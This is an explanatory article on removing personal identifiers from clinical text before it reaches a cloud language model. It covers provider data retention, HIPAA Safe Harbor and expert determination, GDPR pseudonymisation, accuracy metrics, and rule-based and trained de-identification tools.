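# Removing personal identifiers from health data before it reaches a cloud language model

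## What happens to health data sent to a cloud model

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose. Most people use one as a cloud model, which runs on a provider's servers, so anything they send to it leaves their own machine or institution. In medicine, they often send clinical notes, test results or photographs. These usually contain identifiers, which are details such as a name, a record number or a full date that point to a particular person. De-identification means removing or changing those details so that a record no longer readily shows whose it is. Redaction is the crudest way to do this. Someone deletes the identifier or covers it with a mark or label.

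Hospitals have long de-identified records before giving them to researchers. Removing identifiers just before a question goes to a chatbot is newer, and harder in one respect, because the answer must still be useful to the patient whose details were removed. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week.

Here is an invented note of the kind a doctor might send (MRN stands for medical record number):

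> Maria Lindqvist, 47, MRN 4471902, seen 3 March 2026 at St Brannoc's Hospital. Referred by Dr Graves; history of Graves' disease. Returned from Manaus, Brazil, on 20 February. Fever since 27 February. Works as a harbour pilot.

### From the keyboard to the provider and back

Suppose St Brannoc's is an American hospital, and one of its doctors pastes the note into a program on a ward computer and asks what might explain the fever. The program combines the note and question into one request and sends it through the provider's API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model. The program may also save a copy in the hospital's own logs.

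Encryption protects the request while it crosses the internet, but the model works on readable text, so someone at the receiving end has to decrypt it first. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its US or European addresses, so a second company's equipment handles the readable note before the model receives it. The model then computes an answer, and copies of the data start to accumulate. OpenAI's defaults for API customers are as follows; other providers set their own.

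| Where a copy can sit | What it holds | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache on the processing machine | Encrypted numbers that the model computed from the text | Up to 24 hours |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Prompts and replies, with the verdicts of automated checks for misuse | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it |
| Stored response, on OpenAI's Responses API | The response data | At least 30 days, unless the developer turns storage off |
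| Uploaded files and saved conversations | Their full content | Until the customer deletes them |
| Outside tools that the model calls | Whatever the model sends them | As the tool's owner decides |

OpenAI does not train its models on API data unless the customer opts in, and approved customers can have most logging switched off. Even then, people may still see some text and images. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend those terms for a particular customer's use of a model while it investigates severe risks, and its staff may then read content flagged by automated checks. It also scans every incoming image for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspect images for manual review, regardless of the customer's terms. A clinic's photographs of children's skin conditions could plausibly trigger a false alarm.

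The model's reply returns by the same route and often repeats the patient's name. It is then stored in a chat history or the patient's chart, which creates another copy of the patient's information.

### Whom HIPAA binds

The law that governs these copies depends largely on who sent the text. The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), applies to certain organisations rather than to all health information. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists these organisations as health plans, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats), and health care providers that send health information electronically in connection with transactions such as insurance claims. Many of the rules also apply to business associates, the suppliers that handle patient data for these organisations.

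These organisations have to safeguard protected health information (PHI), which is health information tied to an identifiable person and held by an organisation that HIPAA covers. According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a law firm's copy of the rules, the information must relate to someone's health, care or payment for care, and it must either identify the person or leave a reasonable basis to believe that it could. Because information that could identify someone also counts, deleting "Maria Lindqvist" from the note does not by itself take the rest of it outside the definition.

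The note is therefore PHI for St Brannoc's, and HIPAA requires the hospital to have a contract called a business associate agreement (BAA) with the provider before the provider may handle it. Lindqvist might instead download the same note from the hospital's website and paste it into a chatbot at home. She is not one of the listed kinds of organisation, and the chatbot's owner is not working for one.

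The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says in its guidance on health apps that HIPAA no longer protects records once an app that is neither a covered organisation nor a business associate receives them at the patient's direction. The hospital generally may not refuse to send the records, even if it knows that the app leaves stored data unencrypted, and it is not liable for a later breach at the app. A 2020 court order on patients' right of access limits some of this guidance. If the hospital supplies the app, or has someone supply it on the hospital's behalf, the developer is a business associate and the hospital may be liable for what the developer does.

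Patients have much less legal protection when HIPAA doesn't apply. The United States has no general privacy law, as the privacy lawyer Andrew Crawford pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Washington and Nevada do have laws on consumer health data, and OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) acknowledges that some of what users provide may fall under them. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center therefore overstates the case in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) when she says that only OpenAI's own promises bind it. She also says that OpenAI can change its terms whenever it likes, and the history of the consumer product largely supports this.

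### Products that connect to medical records

OpenAI opened that product to a limited group in January 2026 under the name ChatGPT Health. Medical records reached it through an intermediary company, b.well, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. On 23 July 2026 OpenAI began a general release to US users aged 18 and over, on free and paid plans, under the name Health in ChatGPT. Users can connect Apple Health, One Medical, Function Health and the records of many hospitals, including those that use the widely used record systems Epic and Oracle Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

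In the January version, the records stayed in a separate part of ChatGPT. OpenAI found that more than 70% of its testers' health conversations took place outside that part, so it let the July version use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. For example, ChatGPT can now use a food allergy listed in a hospital chart when the user asks about restaurants.

OpenAI has since loosened two of the terms. At launch it promised not to train its main models on connected records or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's settings. Under the notice of 19 November, less than four months later, it still excludes the synced records, but it may use conversations that refer to them to improve its models unless the user has turned this off. OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT gets permission to use connected records. In July ChatGPT asked by default before using them. New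 connections now follow the user's general setting for plugins (add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services), a change that an earlier version of OpenAI's help page for the product dates to September 2026. The default setting is "Allow low-risk actions", which comes after "Always ask" and "Allow read actions" in the menu.

According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the company deletes synced data within 30 days of a user disconnecting an account, but anything that has already entered a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. Jordan Dale, chief medical information officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, favours patients' use of these tools but told Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, that very few consumers read the privacy policies that cover training and storage.

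OpenAI offers no BAA for the consumer product and does not intend it for hospitals. It sells hospitals a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, which it announced in January 2026. ChatGPT for Clinicians, for individual professionals, followed in April. On 1 September, OpenAI added a link to Epic, an electronic health record (EHR) system, for organisations, with seven launch partners including HCA Healthcare and Boston Children's Hospital (OpenAI, *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026). The link is not available to individual clinicians' accounts.

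OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes how ChatGPT connects to a hospital's Epic records system. An administrator enters the web address used to request records from that system. Each clinician then signs in with their own Epic account and can retrieve only the charts that account can already open. The link is read-only, so ChatGPT cannot place orders or alter charts. A clinician might ask for a summary of a patient's recent history, and OpenAI's sample questions identify the patient by record number or full name. The question therefore includes an identifier, and the retrieved chart presumably contains many more.

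The protection here is contractual. OpenAI does not train on what these customers enter, and administrators get audit logs and control over user access. However, the business associate agreement covers only the features on a published list, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*. The list does not include an improved memory function, so staff should not enter protected health information when they use that function.

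### A filter in the path

A filter is a program that removes identifiers before the text goes to the cloud model. It works in four steps, and every step except sending the text happens on equipment that the user or the hospital controls.

1. Find: the program searches the text and marks whatever it takes to be an identifier.
2. Replace: it puts something else in each marked place and keeps a private list of what stood there. The note might now begin "[NAME_1], 47, MRN [ID_1], seen [DATE_1] at [HOSPITAL_1]".
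3. Send: only the altered text goes to the provider.
4. Restore: when the reply arrives, the program consults its list and puts the original details back, so that the doctor reads about Maria Lindqvist and not about [NAME_1].

Every copy in the table above is made from the filter's output. If the filter misses the record number, all of those copies may contain it, and the hospital cannot retrieve them.

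The filter also has to run somewhere the text passes through. That is easy when a doctor pastes in a note or the hospital's own software assembles the request. It is much harder with the products just described, because the records go from the hospital's system to OpenAI's without passing through the user's device. A filter on Lindqvist's laptop could remove identifiers from the question she types but not from the chart that ChatGPT fetches. To filter the chart, she would have to download it, run the program on it and paste in the result, losing the convenience of the connection. A hospital that uses the Epic link is in much the same position, so it relies on its contract and on OpenAI's advice to use only the patient information that the task needs.

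### Counting the errors

Evaluators judge a filter span by span. A span is a stretch of text that a person or program has marked as an identifier, such as "Maria Lindqvist", the first fifteen characters of the note. With their usual settings, most tools aim to remove eight spans from this note: the patient's name, the record number, the three dates, the hospital, the doctor's name and the city. They leave her age, the country, her job and her thyroid disease. This selection comes mostly from the list of 18 kinds of identifier in HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule.

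Say that a program marks ten spans. Seven are right. It has missed "St Brannoc's Hospital", and it has wrongly marked "47", "Brazil" and the "Graves'" of Graves' disease, which it took for the doctor. Two figures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of true identifiers that the program finds: 7 of 8, or 87.5%.
- Precision is the share of the program's marked spans that are true identifiers: 7 of 10, or 70%.

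When de-identification software has low recall, it misses real identifiers and exposes patients by sending those identifiers to a company that should not have them. Low precision doesn't expose anyone, but it can make the model's answer worse by removing useful details. For example, the model is less likely to suggest malaria if the software has deleted the mention of a patient's trip to Brazil.

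Researchers often merge the two figures into one, F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.70 × 0.875 / (0.70 + 0.875) ≈ 0.78

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a program cannot get a high F1 by marking every word. But F1 gives equal weight to missed identifiers and wrongly marked words. A program with the two figures swapped, 70% recall and 87.5% precision, would have the same F1 but let through 30 identifiers in every hundred instead of 12 or 13. Recall and precision are therefore worth reading separately for a filter in front of a cloud model.

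Measured accuracy also depends on the method of counting. If a program marks "Maria" but misses "Lindqvist" in the name "Maria Lindqvist", strict scoring counts a miss and a false mark, lenient scoring counts a success, and scoring by word gives half credit. A high recall for single identifiers can also look worse when measured by note. At 99% recall, a thousand notes with eight identifiers each would still contain about 80 identifiers when sent out, and if the misses fell at random, about 77 of the notes would contain at least one.

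## Which details identify a patient

To count the identifiers a program misses, people must first agree on what it should find. American tools mostly use the list in Safe Harbor, the HIPAA rule under which data count as de-identified once the holder has removed 18 kinds of identifier and has no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify the person. HIPAA also allows a second method, in which an expert judges the risk. European law has no such list, and whether data count as identifiable depends on how likely it is that someone holding them could tell whose they are.

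### The 18 Safe Harbor categories

The full rule is in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, which lists the categories as A to R. This section groups them by how they appear in medical text.

| Group | Safe Harbor categories | Typical form in a record |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Names | "Maria Lindqvist", "Mrs L.", "her son Erik" |
| Places | Every geographic unit smaller than a state | Street, town, county, ZIP code |
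| Dates | Every part of a date except the year; ages over 89 | Birth, admission, discharge, death, blood test |
| Numbers and codes | Social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers; vehicle and device identifiers; any other unique number, characteristic or code | Page headers, insurance details, the serial number of a pacemaker |
| Contact details | Telephone and fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses, IP addresses | Referral letters, messages sent through a patient website |
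| Images and body measurements | Full-face photographs and comparable images; biometric identifiers such as finger and voice prints | Clinic photographs, dictated recordings |

Dates are by far the most frequent identifiers. They made up 72% of the identifiers in the 100 children's cancer notes used to test de-identification software in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026). Under Safe Harbor, the year may stay but the day and month must be removed, so "3 March 2026" becomes "2026". According to HHS, this also applies to the dates of laboratory tests.

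Ages up to 89 may stay as written. Older patients go into a single group, "90 or older", and the hospital must also remove any year that reveals such an age. HHS gives the example of a patient born in 1910 and treated in 2010, whose year of birth should become "on or before 1920". A program that searches only for phrases like "95-year-old" would miss "born 1931" in a note from 2026.

A hospital may keep the first three digits of a five-digit ZIP code, the American postcode, if the area covered by all ZIP codes starting with those digits has more than 20,000 people. Otherwise it must change them to 000. So 77030, in Houston, becomes 770, but a code that begins with 036 becomes 000. HHS used the 2000 census to list 17 prefixes that must become 000, but it tells hospitals not to rely on that list if the Census Bureau has published newer figures. Hospitals must remove the names of towns and counties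 whatever their population.

Shortening a listed identifier is not enough either. HHS does not allow de-identified data to include patients' initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number.

The last category, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", is a catch-all. HHS's examples include clinical trial record numbers, the barcodes that some systems put on charts and medicines, and a job description such as "current President of State University". They also include some codes computed from an identifier. A hash function turns a record number into a string of characters that looks meaningless, but anyone who knows the function can run it on every possible record number to find the match. A hospital that replaced record number 4471902 with a hash made without a secret key would still be sending an identifier.

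The rule does let a hospital attach a code for its own later use, as long as the code isn't derived from information about the patient and the hospital doesn't share the means of reversing it. A label such as [ID_1] should qualify, since it only marks a position in the filter's private list.

### Whose details count

Safe Harbor covers identifiers of the patient and of their relatives, employers and household members. If the note said that Lindqvist's husband Erik had driven her in from his job at a named shipyard, Erik's name would have to be removed. So would the shipyard's name if Lindqvist worked there too.

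The list does not include clinicians, and HHS says there is no explicit requirement to remove the names of hospital staff, so Dr Graves's name could legally stay in the note. Most tools remove it anyway, because a program that recognises "Graves" as a surname cannot always tell whether it belongs to the doctor, the patient or the patient's sister. Leaving in the name of a patient or relative is a worse mistake than removing a doctor's. A doctor's name can also help identify a patient because it indicates a place and a specialty. Palacios and colleagues cite hospital discharge data from Washington State that omitted patient names and addresses but included the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending physician. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

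Hospital notes are full of shorthand that an outsider would not recognise as identifying. At Texas Children's Hospital, where the 100 cancer notes came from, staff call the hospital "TCH" and refer to "Mark Wallace Tower", internal clinic codes and colleagues' four-digit pager numbers. HHS warned that acronyms known to only a few employees can lead people to redact too much or too little. Software also has trouble with hospital shorthand, which accounted for 61 of the 211 identifiers that one language model missed when its instructions covered only the standard HIPAA categories.

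The catch-all category does not seem to legally require removing some of these terms, though Palacios and colleagues argue that it does. Thousands of patients share "TCH", so it is hardly a *unique* characteristic of any one of them, and a pager number belongs to a member of staff. Geography is a better legal ground for removing hospital and building names, because they usually reveal the city. Whatever the law requires, there is little reason to send a pager number to a cloud model.

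### Quasi-identifiers and actual knowledge

A quasi-identifier is a detail, such as a job or a rare diagnosis, that identifies someone only in combination with others. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together are unique for more than half of US residents. If only the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code are kept, the figure falls to about 0.04%. The rules on dates and ZIP codes therefore greatly reduce the risk from this combination, but they do much less about others, because the list does not mention jobs, family circumstances, diagnoses or life events.

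With the Safe Harbor identifiers removed, Lindqvist's note would still describe a 47-year-old harbour pilot with Graves' disease who had been to Brazil. Most ports have few harbour pilots, so her colleagues would probably recognise her.

The condition about actual knowledge deals with some of these cases. HHS defines actual knowledge as "clear and direct knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient, and describes four situations in which a hospital would have it:

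- The record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.
- The researcher who will receive the data has a relative among the patients, and the details of the relative's operations would make the case recognisable.
- The patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, and the hospital knows that the press covered it.
- Someone has told the hospital that the recipient has a table or an algorithm for identifying the patients.

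A hospital does not gain actual knowledge just by reading research on how to re-identify people, and HHS does not expect it to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. By that reasoning, a hospital could know of experiments in which language models worked out patients' identities and still satisfy the actual knowledge condition, so the condition is a weak protection against a capable recipient.

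Software also cannot meet this condition by itself. A doctor who pastes in a note about a harbour pilot with a tropical fever may well have read about the case in last week's local newspaper, which a filter cannot take into account. Someone who knows the case has to check the text that remains after filtering.

### Expert determination

The other route relies on an expert's judgement instead of a list. A person with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. The expert needs no specific degree or licence, but HHS would look at their training and experience if it investigated. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

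According to HHS, an expert asks whether a detail stays the same over time, whether it also appears in another source that includes names, and how much it distinguishes the person from others. A birth date scores high on all three, while a blood glucose result scores low because it changes from one test to the next and rarely appears with a name outside health care. The risk also depends on how easy it is to get the other source. HHS notes that the list of registered voters was free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same data could be riskier to share in North Carolina.

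If the risk is too high, the expert can remove values, make them less precise or alter them slightly. A common target is k-anonymity, which means every record matches at least *k* people on the details a recipient could look up. With *k* = 2, for example, nobody in a table would be the only person under 30 in their postcode area. HHS does not prescribe a value for *k*.

Expert determination is more flexible than Safe Harbor. In an example from HHS, an expert approves two versions of a data set, one with precise locations and five-year age bands and the other with vague locations and ages in days, after checking that nobody could merge them. An expert could also let exact dates or the city of Manaus stay in the text if enough other details are removed.

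Expert determination also suits imperfect software better. Under Safe Harbor, a note does not comply if the filter leaves in even one listed identifier, however good the filter is on average. An expert can take a known miss rate into account. No expert can examine each note as a doctor sends it, but HHS's guidance refers to certifying the method that produces the data as well as the data themselves. Many experts put an expiry date on their approval because technology and public data change. That seems wise here, given how fast cloud language models are improving.

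A hospital must follow one of these two routes before sending the note, unless it has a business associate agreement with the model's provider.

### Which identifiers carry medical information

Record numbers, insurance numbers and email addresses have no medical use, so a filter can delete any text that might be one of them. Names are nearly as dispensable, although in a short question "Maria" may be the only sign that the patient is a woman. A filter can also delete a pacemaker's serial number, but the make and model may matter.

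Age matters medically because the likely causes of chest pain differ at 17, 47 and 87, as do the normal ranges of many blood tests. Safe Harbor allows the age to stay for everyone under 90. But filters often remove it anyway, because many documents give a date of birth instead of an age, and the filter deletes the date without first calculating the age.

The medical information in dates is mostly in the intervals between them. Lindqvist's fever began seven days after she returned from Brazil, which is compatible with both dengue and malaria. If it had begun two months after her return, malaria would still be possible, but dengue would be very unlikely because it rarely takes more than two weeks to appear. If the dates were reduced to years, her note would show only that she returned, fell ill and saw a doctor in 2026. Safe Harbor prohibits "elements of dates" but does not mention intervals,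 so a filter could remove all three dates and keep the seven days.

Travel is harder to handle because the city can matter medically. Mosquitoes spread malaria in the Amazon, where Manaus is, but the risk in the city of São Paulo is close to nil, so "Brazil" is much less informative than the city's name. It is arguable whether the rule requires removing the city. The rule covers every geographic unit smaller than a state, with no exception for places someone has visited, but HHS allows a hospital to keep a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" in a patient's intake notes when it is unclear whether this is the patient's address, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident. Most tools remove every city, which is legally safer but makes the notes less useful medically.

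The conflict between medical usefulness and privacy is sharpest for her job. A doctor would want to know that she is a harbour pilot, because she boards ships from all over the world. But her job is also the most identifying detail left in the note, and Safe Harbor has no instruction on whether to remove it.

HIPAA has a halfway category, the limited data set, that keeps dates, towns and full ZIP codes. It doesn't help Lindqvist's doctor, because a hospital may use it only for research, public health or health care operations, which HIPAA separates from treating a patient. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify anyone, and the data remain PHI.

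### What each kind of input contains

The mix of identifiers depends a good deal on what someone sends.

| Input | Identifiers to expect | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question | First names, ages, towns, employers | The story itself; details about a relative |
| Discharge summary | Nearly every category, often repeated on each page | Family circumstances, staff names, hospital shorthand |
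| Lab report | Name, date of birth, record and specimen numbers, collection time | Barcodes, the laboratory's address |
| Photograph | Face, tattoos, anything written in view | Information stored in the file |

People who type a question usually describe a situation, often someone else's, and rarely include a record number. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data*, propose a way to grade what patients write in Chinese online consultations. Their scheme distinguishes "I have tested positive" from "My mother has tested positive". It builds on a Chinese national standard that sorts health data into five levels of sensitivity, and puts a full name at level 4, a surname or an exact date at level 3, and a month or year at level 2. Safe Harbor requires removing surnames as well as full names, and months as well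 as exact dates. Unlike Safe Harbor, the Chinese scale measures sensitivity, so a confirmed HIV infection gets the highest level, 5, although the diagnosis alone does not reveal who has it.

Discharge summaries have the widest range of identifying details. Apart from the header, they describe the admission and often the patient's home life. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Scottish team that searched a year of summaries from three large Edinburgh hospitals for details of this sort. The team found that the frequency of these details and the risk they posed varied with patients' ages. A divorce or the ages of someone's children would not identify a patient alone, but the risk grew when several records described the same person. Members of the public at the team's workshops thought that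 children's ages were too much detail to share unless the research needed them.

A lab report is the easiest of the four to clean because most of its identifiers are in labelled fields. The remaining difficulty is that some entries are ambiguous. For example, HHS asks whether "5/97" is a date or a ratio. A patient's set of results can be unique, but HHS treats results as low risk because few people have another copy to compare them with. The patient's own hospital is an exception.

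The only photographs Safe Harbor lists as identifiers are full-face images and "comparable" ones. A photo of a rash on a forearm is neither, but a distinctive tattoo next to the rash could fall under the catch-all for unique identifying characteristics. A wristband in the photo or the file's metadata can also contain a name or a date.

### Personal data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. The guidelines come from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators. In one of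 the board's examples, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, and that is enough to identify them. The GDPR's definition of personal data therefore covers quasi-identifiers.

Data are anonymous, and outside the GDPR, only if the chance of identification is insignificant given the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Cost, time, available technology and legal bans all affect that chance. According to the EDPB, a contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal ban, because the parties can change or ignore it.

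A filter with a private list falls well short of this for the hospital that runs it. The hospital can turn [NAME_1] back into Maria Lindqvist, and must do so to read the reply. European lawyers call such text pseudonymised, and it remains personal data for whoever holds the key. In the United States, HIPAA no longer covers data once they are "de-identified", but Ford and colleagues note that in British and EU law the word means the same as pseudonymised, so data protection law still applies. The EDPB tells organisations not to use the word at all for people who are still identifiable.

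Until recently it was less clear how this applied to a recipient without the key. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, a case that arose after a Spanish bank failed. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced the commenters' identities with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

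The court held that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", according to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). If the codes prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB lost the argument about its own duty to inform people of who would receive their data, because the court judged that duty from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, and it knew who everyone was then. The court sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling applied the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which is very closely modelled on the GDPR according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*, so lawyers expect the same reasoning to hold under the GDPR.

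Under the EDPB's draft, notes that a European hospital filters before sending them to a cloud provider are usually still personal data for the provider, even if the hospital keeps the key. A provider that processes text on the hospital's behalf is a processor, and the board assesses a processor's data from the hospital's point of view. If the hospital can identify Lindqvist, the filtered note is personal data for the provider too, and the provider has a processor's legal obligations. The board treats recipients that pursue their own purposes differently, and gives the example of an independent research institute that receives extracts from patient records and takes no instructions from the hospital. The institute's data are personal only if the institute itself could identify someone, though the hospital must still treat its own copy as personal data.

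These guidelines are a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, the EDPB's separate guidelines on pseudonymisation were also still a consultation version in February, when the board published feedback from a 115-person meeting on the court's judgment and related questions.

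The law may also change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR and other digital laws through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. They want to keep the present definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, but they still have to negotiate both points with the European Parliament.

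## Finding identifiers in text with rules, word lists and trained taggers

For about 30 years, developers have looked for identifiers using patterns, lists of names and places, and details from the patient's own record. More recently they have used taggers, which are trained models that give every word or word-piece a label such as "name" or "not an identifier". Many tools combine these methods because each one misses identifiers that another finds.

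### Patterns

A regular expression is a short formula for what a piece of text looks like. This one finds record numbers:

```
\bMRN:?\s*\d{6,8}\b
```

The pattern matches the letters "MRN", a colon if there is one, any spaces, and then six to eight digits. The `\b` at each end marks the edge of a word, so the pattern won't match the first eight digits of a longer number. It finds "MRN 4471902" in Lindqvist's note but would miss "hospital no. 4471902" and "MRN 447-1902". A developer could drop the letters and match any seven digits, but then the filter would also delete a viral load of 1250000.

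A pattern for dates looks like this:

```
\b\d{1,2} (January|February|March|April|May|June|July|August|September|October|November|December)( \d{4})?\b
```

The pattern finds all three dates in the note, with or without a year, but misses "March 3", "3/3/26" and "the day after Carnival". Another pattern could catch dates with slashes, but it would also mark a pain score of "7/10". If the developer makes the first pattern ignore capitalization to catch "3 march", it will also mark "10 may" in "a dose of 10 may help".

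Checking the neighbouring words removes some of these false matches. In *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008) describe deid, a free program they built for intensive care nurses' notes. The program treats digits in the form 555-0123 as a phone number unless a term such as "tidal volume" comes just before them. Even so, about 38% of its false matches were numbers, mostly measurements of the patient's body.

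Some identifying numbers also include a check digit, which is calculated from the other digits. In a British NHS number it is the last of the ten digits, and by recalculating it a program can rule out about ten in eleven random ten-digit numbers. Lindqvist's record number has no check digit.

### Word lists

Names have no fixed form, so programs look them up in lists. Any long list of American surnames includes "Graves", and a simple search would delete both the doctor's name and the name of the disease from "Referred by Dr Graves; history of Graves' disease". Taking "Graves" off the list would leave both in place. In *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020) counted 16,095 names in US census and Social Security data that were also medical terms or common English words.

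The deid program classifies such names as ambiguous and deletes them only when the context points to a person, for instance after "Dr" or "wife", or when a first name and a surname appear together. It would therefore delete "Graves" in "Dr Graves" but keep it in "history of Graves' disease". However, once the program has found a name, it scans the note again and deletes every other occurrence, because a nurse may write "son Erik" once and just "Erik" from then on. In Lindqvist's note, this second scan would probably delete the name of her disease.

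Context rules can also match text that isn't a name. Nurses write "PERL, MAE" for "pupils equal, reactive to light, moves all extremities". The program deleted it because it looked like a surname followed by a first name.

Philter, which Norgeot and colleagues built at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), also uses grammar. It labels each word's part of speech, so it can keep "White" in "White fluid", where it is an adjective, and delete it in "John White". Grammar does not help with "Graves", which is a proper noun both as a surname and in "Graves' disease". A pattern that protects the whole phrase "Graves' disease" before the search for names begins would help, and Philter does start with 133 patterns for text that is safe to keep.

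Philter and deid differ more in how they treat unfamiliar words. Philter checks any words it has not yet classified against a list of about 195,000 safe words and deletes those that are not on it. Philter would therefore probably delete "Manaus", while deid would probably leave it in because it is unlikely to be on a list of places near an American hospital.

This caution raises recall and lowers precision. On 2,000 UCSF notes, Philter found 99.5% of identifying words with a precision of 78%, while deid found 85% with a precision of 91%. Philter had an advantage because Norgeot and colleagues had developed it on other notes from the same hospital. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) cites a later comparison by other researchers in which Philter's recall was 92% and deid's was 87%.

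Lists of places also have to be local. With lists of nearby towns and hospitals, deid found 97% of the locations in its development notes, but without the site's own lists of names and places it found only 37%, partly because of hospital acronyms. It still missed only one patient name in 54, because words like "Mr" and "Ms" usually came before them. A hospital that installs such a tool therefore has to list its own building names and abbreviations. According to *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, the lists and rules of these systems typically take experts months of work.

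When three clinicians, each working alone, marked identifiers in the deid notes, their recall ranged from 63% to 94%, with an average of 81%. The deid program reached 97% on the same notes, although its developers had used those notes to refine it.

### Matching against the patient's own record

A patient's chart has separate fields for name, date of birth, record number, address and next of kin, so a program can copy those values and search the patient's notes for them. HMS Scrubber, a free tool for pathology reports, takes identifiers from the structured part of a report and looks for them in the text, according to *Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran's health administration clinical documents*.

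Searching a note for identifiers already listed in the patient's record is the most certain method because the program doesn't have to guess what a piece of text is. If a patient named Lindqvist has the record number 4471902, the program can find it whether the note calls it an MRN, a hospital number or nothing at all, and a seven-digit number is very unlikely to match by accident. The method also finds surnames that no census list contains. Dates of birth and phone numbers take a little more work because the program has to try each common way of writing them.

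A match is good evidence of an identifier, but text without a match may still contain one. Lindqvist's chart probably has no field for the city she visited or the day she flew home. It may name Dr Graves as the referring doctor, but a search for "Graves" would also find the disease. Norgeot and colleagues found that UCSF's lists of patient names matched only 80% of the names in the notes, partly because staff misspelled names and mentioned relatives. The lists also included drug names, and the team left the lists out of Philter. Neamatullah and colleagues suggest adding a search that tolerates one wrong letter, which would find "Lindquist", and one that finds record numbers with a missing or swapped digit.

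The filter can use this method only if it has the patient's identity and access to their chart. When a doctor pastes a note into a general-purpose program on a ward computer, the program has neither. A letter from another hospital may contain that hospital's record number, which the local chart lacks. At home, Lindqvist could give a filter her own name, birth date and record number once, but these would help little when she asks about her mother.

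Presidio, a free toolkit from Microsoft, can combine all these methods. Each of its recognisers looks for particular types of identifier. According to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, the credit card recogniser uses a pattern and a check digit, while the date recogniser uses patterns and neighbouring words. By default, Presidio relies on a general-purpose trained model to find names and places. Microsoft explains that users can also list terms to mark always or never, and can attach a recogniser to a single request. A hospital could use such a recogniser to send Lindqvist's details along with her note.

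A hospital would have to do some of this work, because Presidio's standard types include US Social Security and passport numbers but no general medical record number. Microsoft's *Presidio* also states that the tool is not guaranteed to find everything. Companies still run it on text before sending the text to language models. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reported in November that its teams had done so for clients with strict rules on sharing data.

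### How a tagger labels text

Developers who write rules by hand have to foresee every context in which a name might appear, whereas a tagger learns from notes in which people have already marked the identifiers. A standard set of such medical notes comes from a 2014 competition run by i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), in which research teams tested their programs on the same records. According to *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*, the set has 1,304 records from 296 patients and contains 28,867 identifiers, about 43% of them dates. The organisers had replaced the real identifiers with invented ones. They also marked patients' professions, which Safe Harbor does not list, so "harbour pilot" would have counted as an identifier.

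The winning system combined a trained model with keywords and patterns and reached an F1 of 93.6%, according to *Automatic detection of protected health information from clinic narratives*. Later teams got higher scores with neural networks. High scores on a shared set of notes may not carry over to other notes. Norgeot and colleagues recount that the best program in i2b2's 2006 competition failed badly on other notes from the same hospital.

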